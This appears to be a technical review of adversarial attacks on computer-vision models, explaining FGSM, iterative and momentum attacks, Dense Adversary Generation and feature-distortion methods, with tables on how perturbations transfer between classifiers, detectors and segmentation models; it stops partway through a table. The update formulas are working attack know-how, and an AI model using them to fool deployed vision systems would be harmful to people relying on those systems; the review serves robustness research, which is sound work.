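# Cross-task adversarial attacks without a task-specific loss, and why they transfer poorly

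## How adversarial images are made and how vision models are built

An adversarial attack on a computer-vision model changes an image slightly so that the model makes a mistake but a person notices little or nothing. The change is called an adversarial perturbation. Most attacks are designed around one task. For example, an attacker might take an image classifier and work out which pixel changes increase its error. Fewer attacks are designed without a task. In these, the attacker disrupts the internal features that a network extracts from the image, hoping that the same altered image will fool classifiers, object detectors and segmentation models. Published results disagree about how well this works.

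### Three tasks and a shared backbone

A classifier outputs one label for a whole image, usually by giving every possible label a probability and picking the highest. An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022) describes detection as classifying regions instead of whole images. Semantic segmentation outputs a map that gives every pixel a label, such as road, sky or person.

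Models for all three tasks usually have the same two-part design. *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a feature extractor, called the backbone, that feeds a task-specific head. The backbone turns pixels into features, and the head turns features into a label, boxes or a pixel map. The features form a feature map, which is a grid of values computed by one layer of the network. In one common setup, described in *Window Detection In Facade Imagery* (2021), the backbone is a convolutional network of the ResNet family. It turns a 1024-by-1024 colour image, with three values per pixel, into a 32-by-32 grid with 2,048 values in each cell. Early layers respond to edges and corners, while later layers respond to things like cars and people.

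The boundary between backbone and head is partly a matter of convention. In *Mask R-CNN* (2017), a detector that also outlines each object, the backbone runs once over the whole image and the head runs separately on each candidate region. One version puts the last ResNet stage in the head, while another keeps it in the backbone.

Classification, detection and segmentation need different information from the features. Goldblum and colleagues note that for classification, the features must identify what is in the foreground, but not how many objects there are or where they are. Detection needs locations precise enough to draw boxes, and segmentation needs locations precise to the pixel. Two models can therefore share a backbone and still depend on different parts of its output.

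Engineers rarely train a backbone from scratch. They take one already trained on a large dataset and continue training it on the new task, which reduces the amount of task-specific data they need and often the computation. The large dataset is very often ImageNet, whose standard version has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Segmentation models have long reused backbones this way. *Recent progress in semantic image segmentation* (2018) traces their backbones to image classifiers, first VGG-16 and later ResNet. The practice is still current. In *VisionHOPE*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a new backbone on ImageNet and then moved it to detection and to segmentation, each time with a standard head.

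This reuse is the main reason to expect that one perturbation might damage several tasks, since their models may have started from the same weights. But in detection and segmentation, engineers normally let the backbone's weights change during the second round of training, and Goldblum and colleagues call freezing the backbone atypical.

### How researchers score the three tasks

Accuracy, the score for classifiers, is the share of test images that the model labels correctly. A model that labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly has an accuracy of 80%. If an attack leaves only 200 correct, accuracy falls to 20%.

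A predicted box or pixel map seldom matches the truth exactly, so the other two scores rest on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that prediction and truth share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, they overlap on 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, which gives an IoU of 0.67. That detection counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

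Mean average precision (mAP) builds on such a threshold. Suppose the test images contain two dogs, and the detector outputs three "dog" boxes. In order of confidence, they are right, wrong and right. At the first correct box, one box out of one is right, a precision of 1. At the second, two out of three are right, a precision of 0.67. The average precision for dogs is the mean of the two, 0.83. If the average precision for cats is 0.50, the mAP over both classes is 0.67. An attack can lower this score by making the detector miss objects or add confident boxes where there is nothing. If the detector missed the second dog, that dog would count as 0, and the average precision for dogs would drop to 0.50.

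On COCO, the standard detection dataset, the usual score also averages over several IoU thresholds, some of them strict. This makes it lower than mAP at the single threshold of 0.5, so the two are not directly comparable.

Segmentation is measured by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the average of the IoUs for each class. Suppose 60 of an image's 100 pixels are road, and a model labels 50 pixels as road, 40 of them correctly. The IoU for road is 40 / (50 + 60 − 40) = 0.57. The IoU for the other class, "not road", is 30 / 60 = 0.50, so the mIoU is 0.54, although the model labelled 70% of the pixels correctly.

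Good scores differ a lot between tasks. Peng and colleagues' largest model reached 85.6% accuracy on ImageNet, a box score of 50.5 on COCO and 51.8 mIoU on the segmentation dataset ADE20K. These scores were at or near the top among backbones of similar size. A ten-point drop is therefore a larger relative loss for a detector than for a classifier.

### The pixel budget

An attacker who could change an image without limit could always fool the model, so researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the most that any pixel value may change. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8 allows a value of 120 to become anything from 112 to 128, a change of up to about 3% of the full range. A budget of 16 allows anything from 104 to 136, or up to about 6%. Papers that rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 write these budgets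 as 8/255 and 16/255. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) kept most of its experiments at or below 16 because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why very small changes to an image can have a large effect on a model's output. A unit in a linear model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each change stays fixed. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If the weights are equal in size, the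 coordinated change moves the sum about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as far as random noise typically does. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

### Following the gradient

That argument leads directly to the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training a classifier means lowering a loss J, normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.1; at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training computes how the loss depends on the network's weights and adjusts the weights. FGSM holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss depends on the pixels, and moves the pixels so that the loss rises:

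$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here x is the clean image, y is its correct label, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient, which holds one slope for every pixel value. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative, so every pixel value moves up or down by the full budget. The attack needs one backward pass through the network. Kurakin and colleagues ran it against the classifier Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. It halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets.

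A single large step trusts the slope at the starting point over the whole distance. Kurakin and colleagues therefore repeated the method in small steps and recomputed the gradient each time. This is iterated FGSM (I-FGSM), also called the basic iterative method:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}, \quad x_0 = x$$

The step size α was 1 in their experiments, and Clip keeps each pixel within ε of its original value.

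*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set the standard form of projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the same update as I-FGSM but can start from a random point inside the budget. Clipping is then essential because PGD can leave the budget, whereas I-FGSM with a step of ε divided by the number of steps cannot, as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out. Many papers use the two names almost interchangeably.

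Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, all of them small (handwritten digits and CIFAR10). The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggests that a better gradient method could improve little on PGD against the model that supplies the gradient, though there turned out to be much room for improvement against other models.

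### Surrogates and overfitting

Every formula above uses the gradient, which can't be computed without the model's weights. An attack with access to the weights is called a white-box attack, and one without it is called a black-box attack. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark, divides black-box attacks into those that query the target model for its scores or labels and those that never query it. In the second kind, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model whose weights are available and hopes that it also fools the target model. If it does, the attack is said to transfer. When the target also performs a different task from the surrogate, this is called cross-task transfer.

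Papers measure transfer differently. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a fooling rate over only the images that already fool the surrogate, while Wang and colleagues divide by all the attacked images. The two rates can differ greatly when an attack often fails on its own surrogate.

More steps make an attack stronger on the surrogate but can make it weaker on other models. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) showed this with Inception v3 as the surrogate. FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of images and I-FGSM on 100%, but on Inception v4, a related classifier, FGSM succeeded on 28.2% and I-FGSM on 22.8%. Dong and colleagues argued that FGSM "underfits" because its straight-line approximation of the loss is poor. I-FGSM, in their account, greedily climbs to the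 nearest peak of the loss, whose position depends on the surrogate's particular weights. The perturbation therefore "overfits" the surrogate, much as a network can memorise its training images and then fail on new ones.

### Momentum, random transformations and translation averaging

Three remedies for overfitting became the usual loss-based baselines, that is, attacks that still follow a task's loss.

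**Momentum (MI-FGSM).** Dong, Liao and colleagues replaced the current gradient with a running total of past gradients, so that one odd slope cannot redirect the attack:

$$m_t = \mu \, m_{t-1} + \frac{d_t}{\|d_t\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(m_t)$$

Here d_t is the current gradient, ∇ₓJ at x_t, and m_t is the running total, which starts from zero. Dividing d_t by the sum of its absolute values, ‖d_t‖₁, puts the gradients from all steps on the same scale. The factor μ sets how slowly old gradients fade. When μ = 0, the method is the same as I-FGSM. In the experiment above, momentum raised the success rate on Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, while the rate on the surrogate stayed at 100%.

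**Random input transformations (DIM).** Networks overfit less when their training images vary. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to attacks. At each step, with probability 0.5, the attack resizes the image at random and pads it with zeros before computing the gradient, so the perturbation has to work at many sizes and positions. This raised I-FGSM's success rate from Inception v3 to Inception v4 from 14.8% to 35.5%, and adding momentum raised it to 63.9%. Dong, Liao and colleagues reported 22.8%, rather than 14.8%, for I-FGSM on the same pair of models. Because test images and settings affect these rates so much, it is better to compare attacks within a paper than across papers.

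**Translation averaging (TI, or TIM).** Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, noticed that classifiers with defences base their labels on different image regions than ordinary classifiers do. Their attack seeks a perturbation that works on average over copies of the image shifted by up to ten pixels in each direction. Computing a gradient for every copy would take 441 gradients per step, but convolutional networks respond almost identically to slightly shifted images, so blurring a single gradient has nearly the same effect.

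### How well transfer between classifiers works now

Wang and colleagues ran over a hundred attacks under common settings, with 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of 16/255 and, for most attacks, a ResNet-50 surrogate. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier got wrong. ResNet, VGG and Inception are convolutional networks, which slide filters across the image, while ViT and Swin are transformers, which relate patches of the image to one another. DiffPure is a defence that cleans the image with a generative model before classification. The DIM and TIM rows include momentum.

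| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 13.3 |
| DIM | 98.7 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 19.9 |
| TIM | 97.8 | 57.9 | 38.9 | 15.3 | 19.0 | 32.3 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 88.9 |

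The I-FGSM row shows overfitting, with nearly perfect success on the surrogate and the lowest success rate in every other column. Adding translation averaging to momentum barely helps on undefended classifiers and lowers success on Swin, but it more than doubles success against DiffPure, which fits its original purpose of attacking defended models. The older attacks all do much worse on the transformers than on VGG-16.

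OPS, the recent attack in the last row, combines many transformations with random perturbations and fools at least nine in ten images on every undefended classifier in the benchmark. Transfer between ImageNet classifiers therefore no longer has to be weak at this budget, and beating only MI-FGSM or DIM is weak evidence for a new attack. Many of the recent attacks improve their results by computing gradients on many altered copies of each image, and Wang and colleagues want papers to report this extra computation. The success rates here also count any wrong label as a success. When the attacker had to produce one chosen label, OPS succeeded on only 19.7% of images on VGG-16.

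Transfer also depends on the surrogate. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 classifiers and found that perturbations transfer better from surrogates whose training included adversarial images. Wang and colleagues warn that newer downloadable weights for the ResNet family are more robust than the older ones, so two papers that report attacks on "ResNet-50" may have used different weights. All the targets in their tables, like the surrogate, output one label for the whole image.

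## What cross-task transfer means and how well loss-based attacks achieve it

Transfer between two classifiers is easy to count because each label is either right or wrong. Detectors and segmentation models don't give a single right-or-wrong answer for each image, so researchers measure cross-task transfer by how much the target model's score on its own task falls. For example, they might compute perturbations on a detector and measure how much the same altered images lower a segmentation model's mIoU.

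### Separating the task from other differences

A surrogate and a target can differ in several ways at once. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, distinguished transfer between copies of one architecture trained on different data, transfer between architectures built for the same task, and transfer between tasks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, also treats transfer between tasks separately. Wang and colleagues use a wider category, cross-domain transfer, which includes both changes of task and changes in what the images show. These changes are worth separating because the images can change while the task stays the same. For example, a perturbation that fools a classifier of street photographs may also fool a classifier of medical scans, and both models perform the same task.

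Most comparisons change several things at once. An ImageNet classifier and a COCO detector differ in their task and training images, and often in their backbone, so when a perturbation fails to transfer between them, the difference in task may not be the cause. The most informative experiments hold the backbone fixed and change the task, or hold the task fixed and change the backbone. "The same backbone" can mean two heads on one set of frozen weights, two models fine-tuned separately from the same weights, or two models that share only an architecture.

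### Joint attacks on known tasks

An attacker who has the weights of every target does not need transfer at all. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives the objective for this case, which is to find one perturbation within the budget that maximises a joint loss over all the outputs. With the joint loss written as a weighted sum, this is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{t} w_t \, J_t(x + \delta, y_t)$$

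where δ is the perturbation, and J_t, y_t and w_t are the loss, the correct output and the weight for task t.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Task Adversarial Attack*, trained a network to generate perturbations using a weighted sum of the tasks' losses. They took the logarithm of each loss before summing, which kept the task with the largest loss from dominating. The generator has one encoder shared by all tasks and a separate decoder for each. They tested it on indoor photographs, with a perturbation budget of 5, against a network that performs segmentation and estimates depth and surface direction. Segmentation mIoU fell from 18.63 to 1.29, and the average error in surface direction rose from 33 to 70 degrees. Generators trained on one task at a time did almost the same damage (1.34 mIoU), so sharing the encoder mainly saved memory and time.

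The attack by Guo and colleagues does not show cross-task transfer, because the attacker knew all three tasks. Each decoder also produced its own perturbation, so no single altered image had to fool every task. They tested transfer to a second network, whose mIoU fell from 21.00 to 8.84, but that network performs the same three tasks.

Fooling models for two tasks with one perturbation can be hard even when the attacker has both models. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) used PGD with a budget of 8 to attack CLIP, a model that matches images with texts, and a detector whose backbone started from CLIP's weights.

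| PGD attack on | Detector (mAP) | CLIP (correct match ranked first, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | 24.0 | 46.2 |
| The detector | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| CLIP | 20.3 | 0.1 |
| Both, with the losses added up | 0.0 | 39.1 |

Each single-model attack destroyed the performance of the model it targeted but lowered the other model's score by only 9% or 15%, even though the two models have a common origin. Adding the two losses together barely helped. Liu and colleagues found that the two gradients often pointed in different directions and that the detector's gradient tended to dominate. They then attacked the models one after the other, using 6 of the 8 levels of budget on the detector and 2 on CLIP. This left the detector's score at 5.1 and CLIP's at 0.24. The budget therefore allowed a perturbation that badly damages both models, but the summed-loss attack had not found it.

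### Dense Adversary Generation

The reference experiment on loss-based transfer between tasks is still the one by Xie and colleagues from 2017. It builds on the fact that detection and segmentation both consist of many small classifications. Segmentation models classify pixels, and the detectors they studied classify candidate boxes that the model first proposes. Their attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), tries to make all of these classifications wrong at once. *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026) credits DAG as the first attack on either task, although Xie and colleagues list two concurrent papers on segmentation.

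For each image, DAG draws a random rule that replaces every class with a different one, so that all dog pixels might have to become train pixels. It leaves the background alone. Its loss is

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[ f_{l_n}(x, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(x, t_n) \right]$$

where t_n is one of N pixels or boxes, l_n is its correct class, l′_n is the wrong class assigned to it, and f_c is the model's raw score for class c. Lowering L pushes the correct class down and the wrong class up. Each iteration has three steps:

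1. Find the pixels or boxes that the model still classifies correctly.
2. Add up the gradients for those alone.
3. Rescale the total so that its largest pixel change is 0.5, and add it to the image.

DAG stops when the model gets nothing right any more, or after 200 iterations for segmentation and 150 for detection.

When DAG attacks an object detector, the altered image can lead the detector to propose new boxes, which it may then classify correctly. DAG therefore starts from about 3,000 candidate boxes per image instead of the usual 300 and attacks those that overlap an object. Most new boxes then lie within a few pixels of one DAG has already attacked.

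Xie and colleagues computed perturbations on segmentation models with an AlexNet or VGG-16 backbone and on Faster R-CNN detectors with a ZFNet or VGG-16 backbone. On the main test sets, DAG reduced every model's score to below 6. Transfer between detectors depended heavily on the architecture. Perturbations from one ZFNet detector lowered the mAP of a second ZFNet detector, trained on more data, from 61.07 to 22.15. The same perturbations lowered a VGG detector's mAP only from 69.14 to 66.01.

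The cross-task test used 687 images that none of the four models had been trained on. A fifth model, R-FCN, is a detector with a ResNet-101 backbone. It supplied no gradients and was tested on 110 images. The table gives mAP for the detectors and mIoU for the segmentation models.

| Perturbation from | ZFNet detector | VGG detector | AlexNet segmentation | VGG segmentation | R-FCN detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
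| None | 56.83 | 68.88 | 35.73 | 54.87 | 80.20 |
| ZFNet detector | 5.14 | 66.63 | 31.74 | 51.94 | 76.00 |
| VGG detector | 54.96 | 7.17 | 34.53 | 43.06 | 74.50 |
| AlexNet segmentation | 55.61 | 68.62 | 4.04 | 54.08 | 77.09 |
| VGG segmentation | 55.24 | 56.33 | 33.99 | 4.10 | 73.86 |
| Sum of the first three | 5.02 | 8.75 | 4.32 | 37.90 | 69.07 |
| Sum of all four | 5.05 | 5.89 | 4.51 | 5.09 | 64.52 |

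The VGG segmentation model loses 93% of its score under its own perturbation, falling from 54.87 to 4.10. It falls to 43.06 (a 22% loss) under a perturbation from the VGG detector and to 51.94 (a 5% loss) under one from the ZFNet detector. The AlexNet segmentation model performs the same task as the VGG one, yet its perturbation lowers the VGG model's score by only 1%. In this experiment, changing the backbone hurt transfer more than changing the task did. The pattern is similar in the opposite direction, where the VGG detector loses 18% under the VGG segmentation model's perturbation and 0.4% under the AlexNet segmentation model's.

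A 22% loss is still small next to 93%. Both kinds of VGG model also normally started from ImageNet weights, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a shared architecture from that of shared starting weights. Newer models show the same pattern. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026), an attack on a ResNet-50 detector cut a ResNet-50 instance-segmentation model from 19.8 to 1.5 mAP, but cut a detector with a Swin backbone only from 31.8 to 17.0.

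### What summing perturbations added

A perturbation made for one backbone barely affected networks with another, so Xie and colleagues reasoned that it should not undo a perturbation made for the other backbone. They added several perturbations together, which amounts to a joint attack on the networks that supplied the gradients. The sum of all four left each of those networks with a score below 6.

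The real test of transfer is on networks that supplied none of the perturbations. The VGG segmentation model lost 31% of its score under the sum of the other three perturbations, compared with 22% under the best single one. R-FCN lost 20% under the sum of all four, compared with 8% under the best single one. Xie and colleagues describe the combined drop as roughly the sum of the separate drops. That is fair for the VGG segmentation model, where the combined drop was 17.0 points and the separate drops add up to 15.5, but it overstates the combined drop for R-FCN (15.7 against 19.4).

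However, the sum was also a stronger perturbation. On a 0-to-1 pixel scale, the typical change was 0.0040 for the sum of all four perturbations and between 0.0015 and 0.0030 for single ones. Some of the gain may come from this extra strength. A fairer test would first shrink the sum to the size of a single perturbation.

### Larger budgets

All of these perturbations are very faint. By the same measure, an FGSM perturbation with a budget of 16 would have a size of about 0.11, at least 36 times that of any single DAG perturbation. *Regional Homogeneity* (2019), whose default budget is 16, found much stronger transfer without a shared backbone. Its surrogate was a segmentation model with an Xception backbone, and its target was a Faster R-CNN detector with a VGG-16 backbone. FGSM lowered the detector's score from a clean 69.2 mAP to 43.1 (a 38% loss), momentum to 41.6 (40%), momentum with random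 input transformations to 36.2 (48%), and the paper's own method to 31.6 (54%).

That comparison has no random-noise control, and another experiment in the same paper suggests that it needed one. The paper's method produces the same striped pattern for every image. On a classifier trained to resist attacks, this pattern raised the error rate by 24.6 percentage points. Stripes with random signs, which use no gradient, raised it by 14.0 points, more than momentum with random input transformations did (10.8). Some of the damage to the detector may therefore come from the strong stripes themselves, regardless of which model the attacker used.

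Some loss-based attacks transfer even less well. *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018) reports that attacks on ImageNet classifiers had no visible effect on two kinds of detector, which it attributes to cropping. Transfer can also be weak within a single task. *SegTrans* (2025) reports that existing attacks often transfer poorly from one segmentation model to another. A low cross-task result is therefore hard to interpret without a same-task result on the same target.

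### Measuring transfer fairly

A random-noise control tests whether a perturbation's effect depends on its pattern or only on its strength. Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, which keeps its strength but destroys its pattern. The VGG segmentation model scored 65.49 on the clean images of the main test set, 65.47 with the shuffled perturbation and 4.09 with the intact one. The control also helps identify false positives. In the cross-task table, the AlexNet segmentation model's perturbation lowers the VGG detector's score by 0.26 points, but this is not evidence of transfer, because shuffled perturbations lowered the same detector's score by about 0.5 points on the main test set.

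The control should resemble the attack, so a striped perturbation should have random stripes as its control. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), which studies printed patches, similarly compares the effect on each target with the effect of a control of the same size.

Scores for different tasks start from different levels, so the fair quantity is the relative drop:

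$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{clean score} - \text{attacked score}}{\text{clean score}}$$

Some targets are also harder to damage than others, whatever the attack. Gu and colleagues account for this with a metric that divides the damage from a transferred perturbation by the damage from one computed on the target itself. If we apply the same ratio to mIoU, the VGG detector's perturbation does 23% (11.8 / 50.8) of the damage that the VGG segmentation model's own perturbation does. Gu and colleagues also warn that the ranking of attacks can change with the choice of targets, so results from one detector and one segmentation model are weak evidence for a general claim.

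For a fair comparison, attacks also need equal budgets and step counts. When Wang and colleagues ran attacks under common settings, some published methods failed to beat older baselines. They also recommend saving the altered images as ordinary image files before testing, because some papers test fractional pixel values that such files cannot hold. This could matter a great deal for DAG, whose single perturbations typically change a colour value by less than half a level out of 255. Rounding to whole numbers would erase many such changes.

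The last problem is that some measures treat the model's own output on the clean image, rather than human annotations, as the correct answer. Guo and colleagues report a "fooling ratio", the share of images whose predicted label changes. One of their classifiers was right on only 78.72% of clean images, so for about a fifth of the images, a change from one wrong label to another, or even from a wrong label to the right one, would count as a success. The effect can be larger with detectors. If a detector draws a false box around a shadow and the perturbation removes it, the detector has improved relative to the annotations but got worse relative to its own clean output, which scores 100 by definition. Such a measure can show how much an output changes, but the result is not comparable with an ordinary mAP or mIoU.

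### The case for attacking features instead

In the DAG experiment, what carried over between tasks followed the backbone. Liu and colleagues suspect that their detector attack failed on CLIP because it overfitted to things that only the detector's task involves, such as bounding boxes. Both findings suggest leaving the loss out. Feature-level attacks do this and disrupt a feature map inside the surrogate instead. The argument that such an attack should work across tasks has three premises:

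1. Models for different tasks compute similar features.
2. An image that disrupts the surrogate's features also disrupts the target's.
3. Disrupted features ruin any output that a head computes from them.

Reusing pretrained backbones is common, which supports the first premise. That premise is trivially true when two heads share one frozen backbone, but much less obvious for a ResNet and a transformer trained on different data.

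The second premise does not follow from the first, because two networks can respond similarly to ordinary photographs but differently to a perturbation fitted to one network's weights. I-FGSM overfits its surrogate in this way when it uses a classifier's loss, and an attack without that loss still depends on the surrogate's weights.

Relying on the third premise is risky because a feature-level attack could change a feature map greatly in directions that don't affect the head's output, and so fail even on its own surrogate. Loss-based attacks avoid this risk because they are optimized directly to cause errors in the surrogate. Heads for different tasks also depend on different parts of the features.

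A failed transfer does not show which premise was false. Comparing the target model's features before and after the attack tests the second premise, and running the surrogate's own head on the altered image partly tests the third.

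## Attacks that push internal features away from their clean values

### One pattern for every image

A feature-level attack maximises some quantity other than a task's loss, and the simplest choice is the size of the features. In *Fast Feature Fool*, Mopuri and Garg (2017) passed a perturbation through a classifier without an image and adjusted it until it caused strong activations (individual values in a feature map) at every convolutional layer. They then added the same perturbation to every test image. They argue that false activations at one layer distort the next layer's activations, and that these errors accumulate until the network can no longer distinguish between images.

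The attack maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \bar{l}_i(\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where δ is the perturbation and l̄ᵢ(δ) is the mean activation that it causes at layer i of K. Because of the logarithm, doubling the activations of a weak layer counts for as much as doubling those of a strong one, so the attack has to raise all the layers together. A plain sum of the activations gave a weaker perturbation.

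A pattern computed on VGG-16 with a budget of 10 changed that classifier's label on 47% of ImageNet validation images. Patterns that Mopuri and Garg moved between five classifiers changed 41% of labels on average.

Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, built a stronger version called GD-UAP, which replaces the mean activation with the L2 norm. The original search gave the network only the perturbation, with values between −10 and 10, but at test time the perturbation is added to an image with values up to 255. GD-UAP corrects this mismatch by adding random noise with the brightness range of real photographs during the search, which raised the share of changed labels on VGG-16 from 45% to 63%. For comparison, random noise of the same strength as the perturbation changed 9%.

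Neither formula contains a label, so the method also works on networks that do not classify images. GD-UAP lowered the mIoU of a segmentation model with an AlexNet backbone from 46.21 to 10.37, and of one with a VGG-16 backbone from 65.49 to 39.08. Random noise lowered their scores by only 0.5 and 1.2 points. On a network that estimates depth, the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth fell from 83% to 46%, below the 64% that would come from always predicting the average depth of the training images.

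Mopuri and colleagues computed each perturbation on the network it attacked, so these are not cross-task results. They note that GD-UAP damaged two segmentation models more than transferred DAG perturbations did, but only GD-UAP used those models' weights.

The experiments support the premise that disrupted features ruin the output. On VGG-16, the relative change in the activations grew from layer to layer. Three versions of GD-UAP shifted the input to the final layer by 0.87, 1.14 and 3.17 times its original size and changed 45%, 63% and 78% of the labels.

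Mopuri and colleagues also proposed a "generalized fooling rate", which compares a model's output on perturbed images with its own output on clean ones. Random noise had a rate of 14% on the AlexNet segmentation model, although the model's mIoU against human annotations fell by only 1%.

### Distance from the clean features

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018) argued in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* that a universal pattern, which does not depend on the image it is added to, overfits the surrogate and therefore transfers poorly. Their neural representation distortion method (NRDM) computes a new perturbation for each image by maximising the distance between the image's clean and altered features.

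The idea behind NRDM comes partly from image restoration. A network can learn to sharpen blurred photographs by minimising the distance between the VGG features of its output and those of the sharp original, because this distance agrees well with human judgements of image damage. NRDM maximises the same kind of distance. Naseer and colleagues had also noticed that as I-FGSM takes more steps, it distorts the surrogate's features less and its attacks transfer less well, whereas the distortion persists when momentum is added.

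The objective is

$$\max_{x'} \; \|F_k(x') - F_k(x)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where x is the clean image, x′ is the altered one, and F_k is the output of layer k of the surrogate. Naseer and colleagues used VGG-16 and the layer conv3-3, the third convolution in its third block. Attacking several layers at once added much computation and little success.

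This objective has an awkward starting point. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_{x'} \|F_k(x') - F_k(x)\|_2^2 = 2\,J^{\top}\left(F_k(x') - F_k(x)\right)$$

where J records how each feature responds to each pixel. At the clean image, x′ equals x, so the difference in brackets is zero and so is the whole gradient. The sign of zero is zero, and no pixel would ever move. NRDM therefore adds random noise to the image before the first step. The noise creates a small difference in the features, which the following steps enlarge.

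Each step then moves every pixel value by the full budget and clips the result:

$$x'_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x'_t + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_t)\}$$

Here g_t is the gradient at step t. Suppose a pixel value was 120 in the clean image, the budget is 16, and the value has reached its upper limit of 136. If the gradient for that pixel turns negative, the next step takes the value back to 120, and another negative gradient takes it to the lower limit of 104. I-FGSM normally takes much smaller steps. NRDM runs for up to 100 steps. The loss-based attacks in the comparison ran for ten, but momentum and DIM had reached full strength by the tenth step.

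The table shows the percentage accuracy of four classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. All perturbations come from VGG-16, with a budget of 16. The defended Inception v3 was trained partly on adversarial images.

| Attack | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ResNet-152 | Inception v3, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 90.2 |
| Fast Feature Fool | 44.0 | 61.7 | 72.8 | 83.1 |
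| MI-FGSM | 2.0 | 16.9 | 24.9 | 42.5 |
| DIM | 0.6 | 12.9 | 20.6 | 32.1 |
| NRDM | 4.5 | 5.1 | 15.6 | 54.2 |

NRDM did the most damage to the undefended Inception and ResNet classifiers, whose designs differ most from the surrogate's. Both loss-based attacks did more damage than NRDM to the defended classifier and to VGG-19, a close relative of the surrogate. Naseer and colleagues describe the loss-based attacks as slightly better on this kind of defended model, but DIM leads by 22 points in the table.

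The surrogate mattered more than the objective. Generating DIM's perturbations on VGG-16 instead of Inception v3 lowered ResNet-152's accuracy from 42.1% to 20.6%. Switching from DIM to NRDM lowered it by only another 5 points.

A feature-level attack can also be weaker on its own surrogate than an attack that uses the task loss. On the small CIFAR10 images, NRDM reduced the surrogate's accuracy to 11.9%, while I-FGSM reduced it to 2.5%.

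### From a classifier to a detector and a segmentation model

For the cross-task test, Naseer and colleagues kept VGG-16 as the surrogate and attacked two other models without using their gradients. These were RetinaNet, an object detector, on COCO images, and SegNet-Basic, a segmentation model, on 233 frames from driving videos. They also tested whether cleaning up the altered image before the model processed it would undo the attack. They used JPEG compression, which discards fine detail; total-variation smoothing, which removes small fluctuations and keeps strong edges; and a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbourhood.

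RetinaNet's scores are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. SegNet's are the percentage of pixels with the correct label.

| Clean-up step | RetinaNet, clean | Budget 8 | Budget 16 | SegNet, clean | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.78 | 22.75 | 5.16 | 79.70 | 52.48 | 32.59 |
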